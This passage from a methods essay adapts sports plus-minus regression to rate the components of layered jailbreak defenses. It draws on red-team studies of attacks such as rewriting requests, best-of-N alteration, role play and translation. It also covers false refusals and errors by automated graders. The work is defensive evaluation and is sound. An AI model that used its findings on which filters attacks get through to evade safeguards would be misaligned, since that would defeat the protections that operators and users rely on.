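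Choosing the size of the lasso penalty was harder. Cross-validation worked poorly, partly because the players with nonzero ratings in one part of the data often barely appeared in another. A single penalty for everyone also shrank the stars' ratings too much. Gramacy and colleagues let each player's penalty vary around an average of 15, which was about the smallest value that eliminated large ratings for players with very little ice time. Tuning a model until its results look plausible is somewhat circular, but a separate Bayesian analysis that estimated the penalty from the data also gave about 15.

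The choice of penalty affects most of the list much more than the top. With an average penalty of 0.1, 98% of players had nonzero ratings, and with a penalty of 4, only 36% did. Michel Ouellet, who played little, was among the best in the league at penalties below 10 and had a rating of zero above that. Datsyuk ranked first at a penalty of 4 and stayed first as the penalty increased, until only he had a nonzero rating.

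At the chosen setting, the vast majority of players had a rating of zero. A player rated zero can still be useful, because the team terms already account for how good his team is. Roberto Luongo, a goalie with the second-best raw plus-minus in the league, got zero because his results were no different from those of his team's backup goalies. Sidney Crosby's rating fell but stayed high once the model accounted for his strong team. Dwayne Roloson, a goalie who had played for four poor teams, had a negative raw plus-minus but a positive rating.

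The hockey model ignores all the time in which nobody scores. A player who halves the scoring of both teams would be valuable to a side protecting a lead, but the model gives that player a rating of zero because the ratio of goals for to goals against hasn't changed. Gramacy and colleagues knew this and doubted that the extra information was worth the extra complexity. They noted that a model of every shift, such as an earlier one by Macdonald, has to fit data in which fewer than 2% of the outcomes are nonzero and the median shift lasts eight seconds. An attack test doesn't leave out the equivalent information, because testers can record every failed attempt.

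### Allowing for the situation

The 2015 study by Gramacy and colleagues extended the model to 69,449 goals and 2,439 players over 11 seasons. More than 35% of those goals came when the teams had unequal numbers of skaters or one had withdrawn its goalie, so the model included terms for each of these situations. It also had a term for each team in each season, to account for influences such as coaching. The researchers did not penalize any of these terms, because shrinking them could have shifted part of a team's or a situation's effect into the players' ratings.

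When the researchers left out the situation terms, Crosby dropped out of the top five, which they attributed to the time he spent on the ice when his team was a player short. When they left out the team terms, many goalies got large ratings, because a goalie who hardly ever leaves the ice is difficult to separate from his team in the data. Both are cases of confounding, in which a third factor influences both who plays and who scores. Similarly, a component that developers almost never switch off could get credit or blame that belongs to the rest of the system.

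The study converts the ratings back to goals to make them easier to read. If a player's coefficient is b, his team is expected to score a share p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) of the goals scored while he is on the ice. If he was on the ice for g goals, his adjusted plus-minus is g(2p − 1). In 2002–03, Peter Forsberg's p was 0.68 and he was on the ice for about 155 goals. That gives him an adjusted plus-minus of roughly +56, the best season in the data. His raw plus-minus was +85, so about a third of it was due to teammates and circumstances.

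### Counting events that are more common than goals

Ratings based on rare outcomes are imprecise, and one response is to count more frequent events. Macdonald fitted separate models to goals, to shots, and to two wider measures that include missed and blocked shots. Shots are roughly ten times as common as goals. The standard error of Crosby's even-strength offensive rating was 0.20 goals per 60 minutes in the goals model and, converted to the same units, 0.07 in the shots model.

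But the two models measure different things. Crosby's rating also fell from 0.83 to 0.42, since counting shots ignores how well anyone shoots. Macdonald defends the shot measures by arguing that, halfway through a season, they predict a team's later results better than goals do. The 2015 study found no evidence for this and reports that goal-based ratings track players' salaries more closely. Salaries are weak evidence, though, because they reflect what teams believe about a player, and teams may overvalue goals. Someone testing a stack with very few breaches faces a similar choice, such as whether to count only fully harmful answers or partly harmful ones as well. The looser count would be more precise, but it could favor a component that mostly stops the milder cases.

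### Separate ratings for offense and defense

A single number also doesn't show how a player helps. In *Adjusted Plus-Minus Ratings*, Ilardi and Barzilai gave each basketball player separate ratings for offense and defense. Steve Nash scored +10.01 on offense and −3.24 on defense, for a total of +6.77. Jamario Moon had a similar total of +7.07, but he scored +3.88 on offense and +3.19 on defense, so a coach who needed a defender would choose him.

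Jacobs explains how to set up such a regression. The outcome is the points scored per 100 possessions by the team with the ball, and every player has two columns in X. A player's offensive column is 1 when their team has the ball, and their defensive column is −1 when the other team has it, so a positive coefficient is good in either column.

Giving each player two ratings doubles the number of coefficients analysts must estimate from the same games. For components of an AI defense, the natural pair would be one rating for breaches and one for false refusals.

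### Players with little data

Every league has players who rarely appear, and some analysts delete them from the model. Watts and colleagues point out that deleting a player's column leaves the player's minutes in the data, so the regression may attribute the missing player's effect to teammates. They instead group together everyone who averaged less than about ten minutes per appearance, and record only how many of these players each side has on the floor. This adds just ten coefficients to the model, one for each count from one to five on the home side and the same for the away side.

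In the 16-season test, the counts reduced the typical error from 12.897 points to 12.856. The gain was tiny but appeared in 13 of the 16 seasons. Deleting the rarely used players without adding the counts was slightly worse than rating every player separately, though the difference could be chance. On average, each rarely used player on the home side was associated with a home margin 1.59 points per 100 possessions lower. Watts and colleagues warn against reading this as a rating of those players, since coaches tend to use them in particular circumstances, such as when a teammate is injured. For a set of stacks that includes a few seldom-used filters, this suggests pooling those filters under a shared coefficient rather than leaving them out.

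Analysts can also replace the assumption that every player is average with a better guess. For example, Rosenbaum predicted each player's rating from ordinary statistics such as rebounds and steals, then averaged that prediction with the regression rating, giving the regression rating less weight the noisier it was.

*Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)* (Petridis and Pelechrinis, 2026) applies the idea to whole lineups. A professional basketball team uses more than 600 lineups in a season, and the average lineup plays only about 17 possessions on offense and 17 on defense. The model rates each lineup separately but shrinks the rating toward a prior value π instead of zero. The penalty is λ times the sum of (b − π)², where b is a lineup's rating and π is the league average plus the five players' ratings from the previous season. A lineup with little data stays near π, while one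 with more data can move away from it if its players complement or hinder each other.

Petridis and Pelechrinis tested the model week by week on the 2023–24 season. For lineups with several hundred possessions, its predictions were barely better than those based on the lineup's raw scoring record. The advantage grew as the data got thinner, and for lineups that had never played before, the model's error was about 5% lower than that of predicting the league average, which is an easy baseline to beat. For new lineups, the whole gain comes from adding up individual ratings, so the test doesn't show how much a separate rating for each lineup adds. It does suggest that individual ratings can help predict how an untried combination of players will do. A developer would want component ratings to do the same for a configuration that nobody has attacked yet, before deploying it.

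## Fitting the model to attack results

The hockey model needs only a few changes to work on attack tests. Each row of data is one attack attempt against one configuration, instead of a stretch of play with one lineup, and attack families replace opponents. An attack family is a group of prompts that use the same technique, such as role play or translation into a rare language. Four invented rows show the layout.

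| Base model | System prompt | Input filter | Output classifier | Attack family | Behavior | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Role play | 17 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | Role play | 17 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | Translation | 17 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Translation | 52 | 1 |

The regression is

log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + m + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + a + u

where p is the probability of a breach, m is a term for the base model, a is a term for the attack family and u is a term for the behavior. The three x's are 1 or 0 for the system prompt, the input filter and the output classifier. One base model and one attack family serve as references, with terms fixed at zero. The constant b₀ is therefore the log-odds of a breach when the reference model, with nothing else switched on, faces the reference attack on a behavior of average difficulty.

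A good component has a negative coefficient, which reverses the sports convention. If b₂ is −2.2, the input filter divides the odds of a breach by nine. It is a strong assumption that this factor is the same for every attack and every model the filter protects. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text the language model finds improbable. It blocked all 100 prompts that ended in a machine-optimized string of characters, and none of the 100 prompts that another attack had built from fluent sentences. A single coefficient for that filter would average the two results and be badly wrong about both. An analyst with enough data can give a component a separate coefficient for each attack family.

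### Which terms to penalize

The fitting procedure chooses the terms that minimize

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) Σ b² + (κ/2) Σ u²

The first sum, over all attempts, is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the observed outcomes. Here y is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The other sums are ridge penalties, with strength λ on the component coefficients b₁ to b₃ and strength κ (kappa) on the behavior terms. In the Bayesian reading, λ is 1 divided by the variance the analyst assumes for the coefficients before seeing data. A λ of 1 means a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, and a λ of 0.1 means about 3.2.

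The constant should have no penalty, because shrinking it would pull every predicted breach rate toward 50%. The terms for base models and attack families also need no penalty if each model and family has plenty of attempts, for the same reason as the team terms in the 2015 hockey study.

Behavior terms need a penalty. A test may cover hundreds of behaviors with only a few attempts at each, and without a penalty, any behavior that nobody breached would get a term of minus infinity. Also, if testers try each of many behaviors exactly twice, once with a filter off and once with it on, an unpenalized fit makes the filter's coefficient twice as large as it should be. Statistical software can estimate how much behaviors vary and set κ accordingly. A regression that treats some of its terms this way is called a mixed model.

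A light ridge penalty is usually enough for the components. A stack has too few of them to need the lasso that Gramacy and colleagues used on hockey players. If earlier tests show that a filter blocks 80% of attacks, shrinking its coefficient toward that result makes more sense than shrinking it toward zero, much as Petridis and Pelechrinis did for basketball lineups.

### The nearest published work

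As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the sports model to layered safeguards, though several contain parts of this approach.

Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination, in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Their data are the right kind for fitting the model, but they compared the results of whole combinations without fitting a regression. Zhou and colleagues divided credit among attacks, not defenses.

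The on-off columns also appear in work outside safety. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) asked two language models for the sum 3 + 2 under 8,192 prompts. Each prompt included or left out ten worked examples, half of them wrong, and could also include one of seven instructions. A regression on which pieces were present explained 72% of the variation in one model's performance and 77% in the other's. The method also has a logistic version for pass-fail results and can add terms for pairs of pieces. Running every combination kept the pieces from being collinear, but it is much easier to do with short pieces of text than with the safeguards of a commercial product.

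Other researchers have used mixed models to study attack success. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) predicts jailbreaks from the model, the attack strategy and the type of harmful request, with random effects for the prompt and the person attacking. It has no terms for defenses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's model is closer, since it has one term for each defense and one for each behavior. But they fitted it to results from attacking defenses one at a time, so it does not estimate what several components do together.

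Another close relative comes from educational testing, where item response models estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties from right and wrong answers. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, treated language models as the students and harmful prompts as the questions. They collected 1.9 million responses from 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, using 315 prompts in ten languages. Their equation is

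log-odds of a safe response = α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

θ is the model's general robustness, β is the prompt's difficulty in English and γ is the extra difficulty of the language. These correspond to the base-model, behavior and attack-family terms, with the signs reversed because the outcome is a safe response. α lets some prompts separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do.

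The remaining two terms cover cases where simple addition fails. δ allows a model to be unusually strong or weak in one language, and τ does the same for a prompt. Fitting the data required both. Grok models gave unsafe answers most often in English (22.0%, against 12.3% in Bengali), while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, and no single language term could fit both patterns. Because γ and τ can trade off against each other, the researchers used a prior that shrinks most values of τ toward zero but lets a few stay large. An analyst who gives a component separate coefficients for each attack family could use the same prior.

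Mixed models also have some official support. The US standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which applies mixed models to 22 language models on three general benchmarks. The benchmarks measured abilities such as scientific knowledge, not resistance to attack.

### Choosing the scale

Adding coefficients on the log-odds scale is a choice, and it can make defenses appear to interact when they do not. The input filter and output classifier from the earlier worked example, without the system prompt, illustrate this.

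| Detectors on | Breach rate | Log-odds | Logarithm of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Input filter | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.30 |
| Output classifier | 0.125 | −1.95 | −2.08 |
| Both | 0.025 | −3.66 | −3.69 |

Suppose we know only the first three rates and want to predict the fourth. On the log-odds scale, the filter contributes −2.20 and the classifier −1.95, which add up to −4.14 before rounding. That gives odds of 1 to 63, or a breach rate of 1/64 (about 0.016). On the log-rate scale, the filter contributes −1.61 and the classifier −1.39. Adding these to the starting point of −0.69 gives −3.69, or a rate of 0.025, which is correct.

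The two detectors in the example miss attacks independently by assumption, yet a logistic regression with an interaction term would estimate that term at +0.48. The 0.48 comes entirely from the model's log-odds scale. An analyst could mistake it for interference between the detectors, because together they stop fewer attacks than their separate coefficients predict. More data would make this mistake more convincing. With 1,000 attempts on each of the four configurations, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.26, and many analysts would dismiss the result as noise, but with 2,000 on each, the standard error would be about 0.18 and the interaction would pass the usual test of statistical significance.

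Leaving out the interaction does not solve the problem. A logistic regression without it, fitted to equal numbers of attempts on all four configurations, predicts breach rates of 49.3%, 10.7%, 13.2% and 1.8%. The errors are small except for the full stack, which a developer would probably deploy, where the predicted rate is more than a quarter too low.

In a similar case, Luo and Han attacked GPT-3.5 with ReNeLLM, which uses another language model to rewrite and disguise the request. The attack succeeded on 95 of 100 requests with no added defense, 50 with two input filters, 9 with two output classifiers, and 4 with all four detectors. Multiplying rates predicts 4.7 successes with all four, while adding log-odds predicts 0.5.

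Not all of Luo and Han's results fit multiplication. When the attack hid the request inside a longer sequence of harmless tasks, multiplying predicted 12 successes in 100, but the combination allowed 16. They also counted a request as breached if any of several dozen tries succeeded, and such rates need not multiply even when the detectors are independent. In another test, the input filters allowed no breaches on their own but three when combined with output classifiers. The added classifiers can only block responses, so they cannot cause a breach, and something else must have differed between the runs.

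A second problem with log-odds is that a component's coefficient can depend on whether the model includes behavior terms. Suppose half of all behaviors are easy to elicit, with a breach rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1. A component that lowers the log-odds by 2 for every behavior reduces those rates to 0.55 and 0.015. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.28, a change of −0.93 in log-odds. The component would therefore get a coefficient of −2 in a model with behavior terms and −0.93 in one without them, so an analyst should not compare coefficients between two such studies. If a component instead cuts the breach rate to a fifth for every behavior, the average also falls to a fifth, so its coefficient on the logarithmic scale is the same in both models.

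The logarithmic scale has its own flaw, which is that nothing keeps the predicted rate below 1. If a bare model has a breach rate of 0.50 and an attack family triples the rate, the prediction is 1.5. One way around this is to follow the structure of the stack:

p = q × s₂^x₂ × s₃^x₃

The probability that the base model writes a harmful answer is q. A logistic regression predicts q from the base model, the system prompt, the attack family and the behavior, none of which can block an answer once it is written. The shares of attacks that the input filter and output classifier let through are s₂ and s₃, and each enters the model only when its x is 1. This model takes more work to fit than a standard logistic regression, but it predicts 0.025 in the example and cannot predict a rate above 1. Ordinary logistic regression is a reasonable substitute when breaches are rare in every configuration,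 because the two scales then nearly agree.

### When a configuration has no breaches

Often, no attack gets through a strong stack. Luo and Han report results for 15 defenses and combinations, each facing five attacks on two models. Of the 150 resulting cells, 43 contain no successful attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards three times on each of 100 behaviors, and no attack succeeded when the stack protected the stricter of their two base models.

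Suppose a bare model has a breach rate of 0.50, and adding one filter leads to zero breaches in 300 attempts. If p is the breach rate with the filter, the likelihood of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which keeps rising as p falls toward zero. The best-fitting coefficient for the filter is therefore minus infinity. Software usually stops at a large negative number and reports a very large standard error, or fails with a warning.

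A ridge penalty makes the estimate finite. If we take the bare model's rate as known, the estimate is the value of b that satisfies 300p = −λb. This value depends mostly on λ.

| λ | Estimated coefficient | Implied breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.43 | 8.1% |
| 1 | −4.24 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | −6.18 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | −8.20 | 0.03% |

The 300 attempts only weakly favor 0.03% over 0.2%, since zero breaches would happen 92% of the time at the lower rate and 54% of the time at the higher one. The data do support an upper bound. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 attacks would fail about 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. (In general, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts.) The first two estimates in the table are above that bound, which means the penalty outweighed the data in those fits.

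The bound also covers only the attacks in the test, and it assumes that the attempts are independent. If three attempts at the same behavior always had the same result, 300 attempts on 100 behaviors would amount to only 100 independent ones, and the bound would be 3%.

For a component with zero breaches, it is useful to report the bound together with the coefficients under several values of λ. Ranking two filters with zero breaches is pointless, since any difference between their ridge estimates comes from the penalty, the number of attempts or the other components tested with them. Testers can get more information by trying the filter in a weaker configuration, where some attacks will succeed. Whether that result carries over to the full stack depends on the scale and on the absence of interactions.

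### How uncertain the estimates are

Ordinary regression software calculates standard errors as if every attempt were independent, but attempts at the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose testers make 30 attempts at each of 100 behaviors, and results for the same behavior have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average breach rate is then 1 + 29 × 0.3, or 9.7, times what it would be for 3,000 independent attempts. The test therefore gives about as much information about that rate as 310 independent attempts would, and a correct confidence interval is about three times as wide as one based on the software's standard errors.

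Resampling by behavior deals with this. From a list of 100 behaviors, the analyst draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each behavior drawn, the analyst includes every attempt at it under all configurations. The analyst then refits the regression, records the coefficients, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of a component's recorded coefficients form its 95% confidence interval.

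Keeping a behavior's attempts together matters because comparisons within a behavior are often more precise than comparisons of averages. One safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study makes several copies of a prompt with some characters changed and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. It reduced the breach rate from 0.74 to 0.65. The confidence intervals, 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.59 to 0.70, overlap slightly. But when the researchers paired the attempts by behavior, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about three times in 10,000. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because each behavior supplied three pairs.

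Whether to resample behaviors depends on what the estimate is for. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed list but not in the wider population. A developer who cares only about 100 named behaviors can keep the list fixed and resample the attempts within each behavior. Someone who wants to know how a filter will do on other harmful requests should resample the behaviors. Even then, the interval is reliable only if the list resembles what attackers will ask for, and nobody draws such lists at random from real attacks.

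Mixed models can give narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages do, but they require assumptions, such as that behavior difficulties follow a normal distribution. They also distinguish between situations that have the same overall rate. An attack success rate of 20% might mean that a fifth of behaviors succeed every time, or that every behavior succeeds one time in five. Keller and colleagues found a difference of this kind between two sets of reasoning questions on which language models averaged about 83%.

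Resampling misses some kinds of uncertainty. A configuration with no breaches has none in any resample, so its interval shrinks to a single point at zero. The ridge penalty's bias remains in every refit, so a heavily shrunken coefficient can have a narrow interval around the wrong value. Resampling also can't reveal that the scale is wrong.

### Predicting configurations left out of the fit

The most direct test of the model is to predict the breach rate of a configuration that the analyst left out of the fit. With three removable components, there are eight configurations. The analyst fits the regression to seven, compares its prediction for the eighth with the measured rate, and repeats this for each of the others. The full stack matters most because developers most often need to predict its breach rate from tests of smaller stacks. With enough attack attempts, this test would show that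 the logistic model predicts a rate of 0.016 in the two-detector example when the true rate is 0.025.

Holding out random rows is a much easier test because other attempts against the same configuration stay in the training data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues show the size of this effect with AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

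| Data left out | Item response model | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| A whole language | 0.875 | About 0.5 for baselines that use the language |
| A whole family of models | 0.834 | 0.863 |

For a new family of models, the elaborate model performed worse than a lookup table that gave each prompt its average safety rate in that language. The two are easy to compare because every model was tested on the same prompts. A developer's regression should have to outperform baselines as simple as that table, such as one that assigns a held-out configuration the breach rate of the strongest smaller stack it contains.

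The study's other comparison is less favorable to additive models. On random rows, removing τ, the term for prompts that are unusually hard or easy in one language, lowered the AUC from 0.940 to 0.888, slightly below the lookup table's 0.896.

The regression has no term for a new base model until someone attacks it. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) repeatedly fitted their methods to 50 language models and predicted the attack success rates of 29 others. With five test prompts per new model, a simple item response model was off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the raw result on those prompts and a measure of how similar the new model's answers were to those of known models reduced the error to 10.8 points. That is accurate enough to decide which models to test first, but far too imprecise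 to estimate the breach rate of a stack when that rate is 1% or 2%.

Held-out tests can also guide the choice of λ. The analyst should hold out whole behaviors or configurations, since a λ that works well on random held-out rows may be too small for an untried configuration. But a stack has far fewer configurations than a basketball team has lineups, and holding out each of eight configurations in turn gives only eight tests, even with thousands of attempts per configuration.

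### A second rating for false refusals

The survey *SoK* (2026) compares 16 defenses on a small open model. Two of them had an attack success rate of 0%, which would give them the best possible rating for breaches, but they also refused every safe prompt. With no added defense, the model had an attack success rate of 2.5% and refused 8% of safe prompts.

The remedy is to fit a second regression for false refusals, much as basketball analysts rate players separately on offense and defense. Each row is a harmless request, and the outcome is 1 if the system refuses it. The columns for the base model and components stay the same, but a term for each harmless prompt replaces the behavior term, and there is no attack-family term. Each component then has two coefficients, one from each regression, and lower is better for both.

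Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for single safeguards give an example of such a pair of ratings. The coefficients below are simple differences in log-odds from the bare model.

| Safeguard added | Breach rate | Breach coefficient | False refusal rate | False refusal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | – | 0.08 | – |
| Guard model | 0.03 | −4.52 | 0.26 | +1.40 |
| Vote over altered copies | 0.65 | −0.43 | 0.20 | +1.06 |
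| System prompt urging refusal | 0.75 | +0.05 | 0.39 | +2.00 |
| Improbable-text filter | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |

The guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers, is effective against attacks but makes the system refuse many harmless requests. The system prompt has the worst trade-off in the table, because it stopped essentially no attacks and made the base model refuse nearly five times as many harmless requests. The breach coefficients alone would make it look about as good as the improbable-text filter, which is nearly useless against this attack but adds no refusals.

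Whether the guard model is worth using depends on what share of requests are attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, these rates imply about 2,500 extra false refusals for every breach prevented. That figure is far too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the harmless prompts were deliberately written to resemble the harmful ones. On a different set of harmless prompts, the system prompt's false refusal rate was 0.86 instead of 0.39. Reports should therefore describe the harmless requests used to estimate a false refusal coefficient, as well as the attacks used to estimate a breach coefficient.

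It also needs the component's version and threshold. Prompt Guard, a small detector of malicious prompts, was one of the two defenses in *SoK* that refused every safe prompt. But when Luo and Han paired Prompt Guard 2 with another input filter, the two together refused only 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts. A detector with a new threshold is in effect a different component and should have its own pair of coefficients.

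The choice of scale also matters for false refusals. A harmless request gets an answer only if every component lets it through, so if the components veto independently, the share of requests the full stack answers is the product of the shares each component lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a false refusal rate of 83% for their full stack of seven safeguards. Adding the seven log-odds coefficients predicts 98%, and multiplying the shares of answered requests predicts 68%. Both predictions are too far off to replace a direct test of the full stack on harmless requests, which takes little effort because it needs no attacker.

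## When the success label is wrong

The regression treats every recorded 0 or 1 as fact, but each one is the verdict of a grader that can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a real breach that the grader codes as 0. A false alarm is any other outcome that the grader codes as 1. If the miss rate is the share of real breaches that the grader misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that it flags, then

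measured rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

### How labelling errors change the coefficients

Suppose a grader has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10%, and a new base model with better safety training cuts the true breach rate from 50% to 1%. The measured rates are

0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 46%

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%

A fiftyfold reduction therefore looks sixteenfold. Nearly all of the distortion comes from false alarms, which make up more than two thirds of the new model's recorded breaches. A grader that missed some breaches but raised no false alarms would record 45% and 0.9%, which is still a fiftyfold reduction.

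Strong components lose the most credit. The table shows this grader's effect on four components, each starting from a true rate of 50%.

| True rate with the component | Measured rate | True coefficient | Measured coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37.2% | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| 10% | 10.8% | −2.20 | −1.95 |
| 1% | 2.9% | −4.60 | −3.36 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | −6.91 | −3.69 |

The weakest component loses a tenth of its coefficient, and the strongest loses almost half. One of the last two lets through ten times as many attacks as the other, but their measured coefficients are too close for a modest test to distinguish.

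Wrong labels distort the drop in breach rate less when it is measured in percentage points. Both measured rates include the same false alarms, so subtracting one from the other leaves 88% of the true drop, whichever component caused it. Shapley values and removal effects on breach rates shrink in the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect graders overstate low attack success rates and understate high ones. The change happens when the true rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the grader's two error rates, which is about 17% here. Most stacks that a developer would deploy have success rates well below that.

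### Errors that depend on the configuration

These calculations assume the grader is equally accurate on every configuration. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers misclassify which patients responded to a treatment. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that errors unrelated to the treatment pull its estimated effect toward zero. If the errors differ between configurations, a component can get too much credit or too little.

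A filter that works as intended can violate the assumption. Suppose that, instead of retraining the base model, the developer adds an input filter that blocks 98% of attempts, whether or not the model would have answered them harmfully. The true breach rate again falls from 50% to 1%. But only another 1% of attempts now produce a harmless answer that the grader could wrongly flag, because the other 98% are blocked and need no grading. The measured breach rate is 0.92%, so the filter gets credit for the full fiftyfold reduction. It looks three times as effective as the retrained model, although both prevent the same number of breaches.

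Graders that refuse to grade cause a similar problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a safety-trained language model as their grader, and it declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses. The attack built from fluent sentences produced 197 of these abstentions, and a second grader judged 152 of those 197 to be breaches. Counting abstentions as failed attacks would have lowered the bare model's breach rate from 0.74 to 0.66. The guard model's rate would have stayed at 0.03, because it blocked nearly everything before grading, so it would have lost eight points of credit.

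An output classifier can also get too much credit, because it does nearly the same job as the grader and may miss the same harmful answers. Suppose both recognize every harmful answer except the 10% that use a certain format. Without the classifier, the true breach rate is 50% and the grader records 45%. With it, the true rate is 5%, but the grader misses all the remaining breaches and records zero, so the classifier appears to block every harmful answer when it blocks 90% of them.

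Automated graders often make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four of them with human labels. On several behaviors, the graders agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth usually did too. One of the four was LlamaGuard-3, which belongs to a family of models that developers also use as filters. Schwinn and colleagues did not test defenses, but they warn that some could make grading even harder, such as training a model to produce garbled text when it is about to give a harmful answer.

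### How often graders are wrong

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their grader against human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The grader uses a language model to score each answer on how fully it complies, how relevant it is, and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. An attempt counts as a breach only if all three scores pass a threshold. This strict rule gave few false alarms (2.3%) and many misses (23.6%).

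| Model attacked | False-alarm rate (95% interval) | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% (1.8–11.2) | 24.7% (16.8–34.8) |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% (0.8–10.2) | 23.0% (17.2–30.1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% (0.6–7.0) | No true breaches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% (0–3.7) | No true breaches |

The intervals overlap so much that the grader may be equally accurate on all four models. The type of harm mattered more, with a miss rate of 11% for cyberattacks and 33% for biology. For GPT-5.5, the grader flagged two of 100 answers, both false alarms, so that model's entire measured breach rate in this sample was grader error.

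The human labels needed correcting too. Reviewers re-examined the 84 answers on which the grader and the human disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and overturned 18 human labels, including all five breaches that humans had first found for GPT-5.5. A review like this can only make the grader look better, because nobody re-examines the answers that the grader and the human both got wrong.

Graders are also inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their grader the same prompt twice, its breach label changed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. That is small compared with the gap between 0.74 and 0.03, but not with the gaps between their weaker safeguards. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's labels, and found 494 breaches where the automated graders had found 402. By the researcher's labels, the graders missed 31% of breaches, and 15% of the answers they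 flagged were harmless. Most of the sampled answers were hard for the main grader to label, so its error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower.

Two graders can differ far more than that. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied best-of-N attacks, which send many randomly altered copies of a request, and used two graders to score the same 12 million answers from a small model. The first grader put the success rate at 0.044 and the second put it at 0.003. In a human audit of 500 answers from a related run, 14% of the answers flagged by the first grader were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. But the second grader also missed more harmful answers. It caught only 30% of those that at least one grader flagged, while the first caught 85%.

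The audit also included 96 answers that both graders had passed, and three were harmful. Those 96 represented 3.8 million answers, so both graders may have missed about 119,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on three cases, but an audit of only flagged answers would have found none of them.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92% and 95% of answers, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. The researchers who built JADES also built one of the two sets. JailbreakBench's grader, which uses a language model to give a single verdict, matched the human labels on 85.5% of the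 second set, but more than a third of its flags were wrong.

A grader's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new stack. HarmBench's classifier agreed with humans on 88% of Mu's first set. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests on undisguised requests, the same classifier was right between 45% and 58% of the time, depending on which model wrote the answers, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the difference is probably because Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another grader had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that any grader gets right.

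### Using several graders

Random errors are the easiest to reduce. Alotaibi and Ahmed graded each distinct response five times, took the majority verdict, and gave identical responses the same label. They sent abstentions to a second grader from a different developer, and the human annotator agreed with 77% of its verdicts. Mu avoided most abstentions by using a model without safety training as the judge.

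A majority vote can't correct errors that every vote shares. When the five verdicts were split, the human agreed with the majority only 56% of the time, no better than chance. Combining different graders doesn't solve this either, since Schwinn and colleagues found no clear relation between their graders' average score and the human ratings.

### Checking a sample by hand

Human labels can reveal errors that the grader shares with a defense, but only if the labeled answers are sampled properly. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, which deals with unreliable diagnosis codes, requires the checked cases to be exchangeable with the full data. For a stack, this means drawing answers at random from every configuration, including answers that the grader passed. A sample from the bare model alone would not reveal that an output classifier lets through exactly the harmful answers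 that the grader misses.

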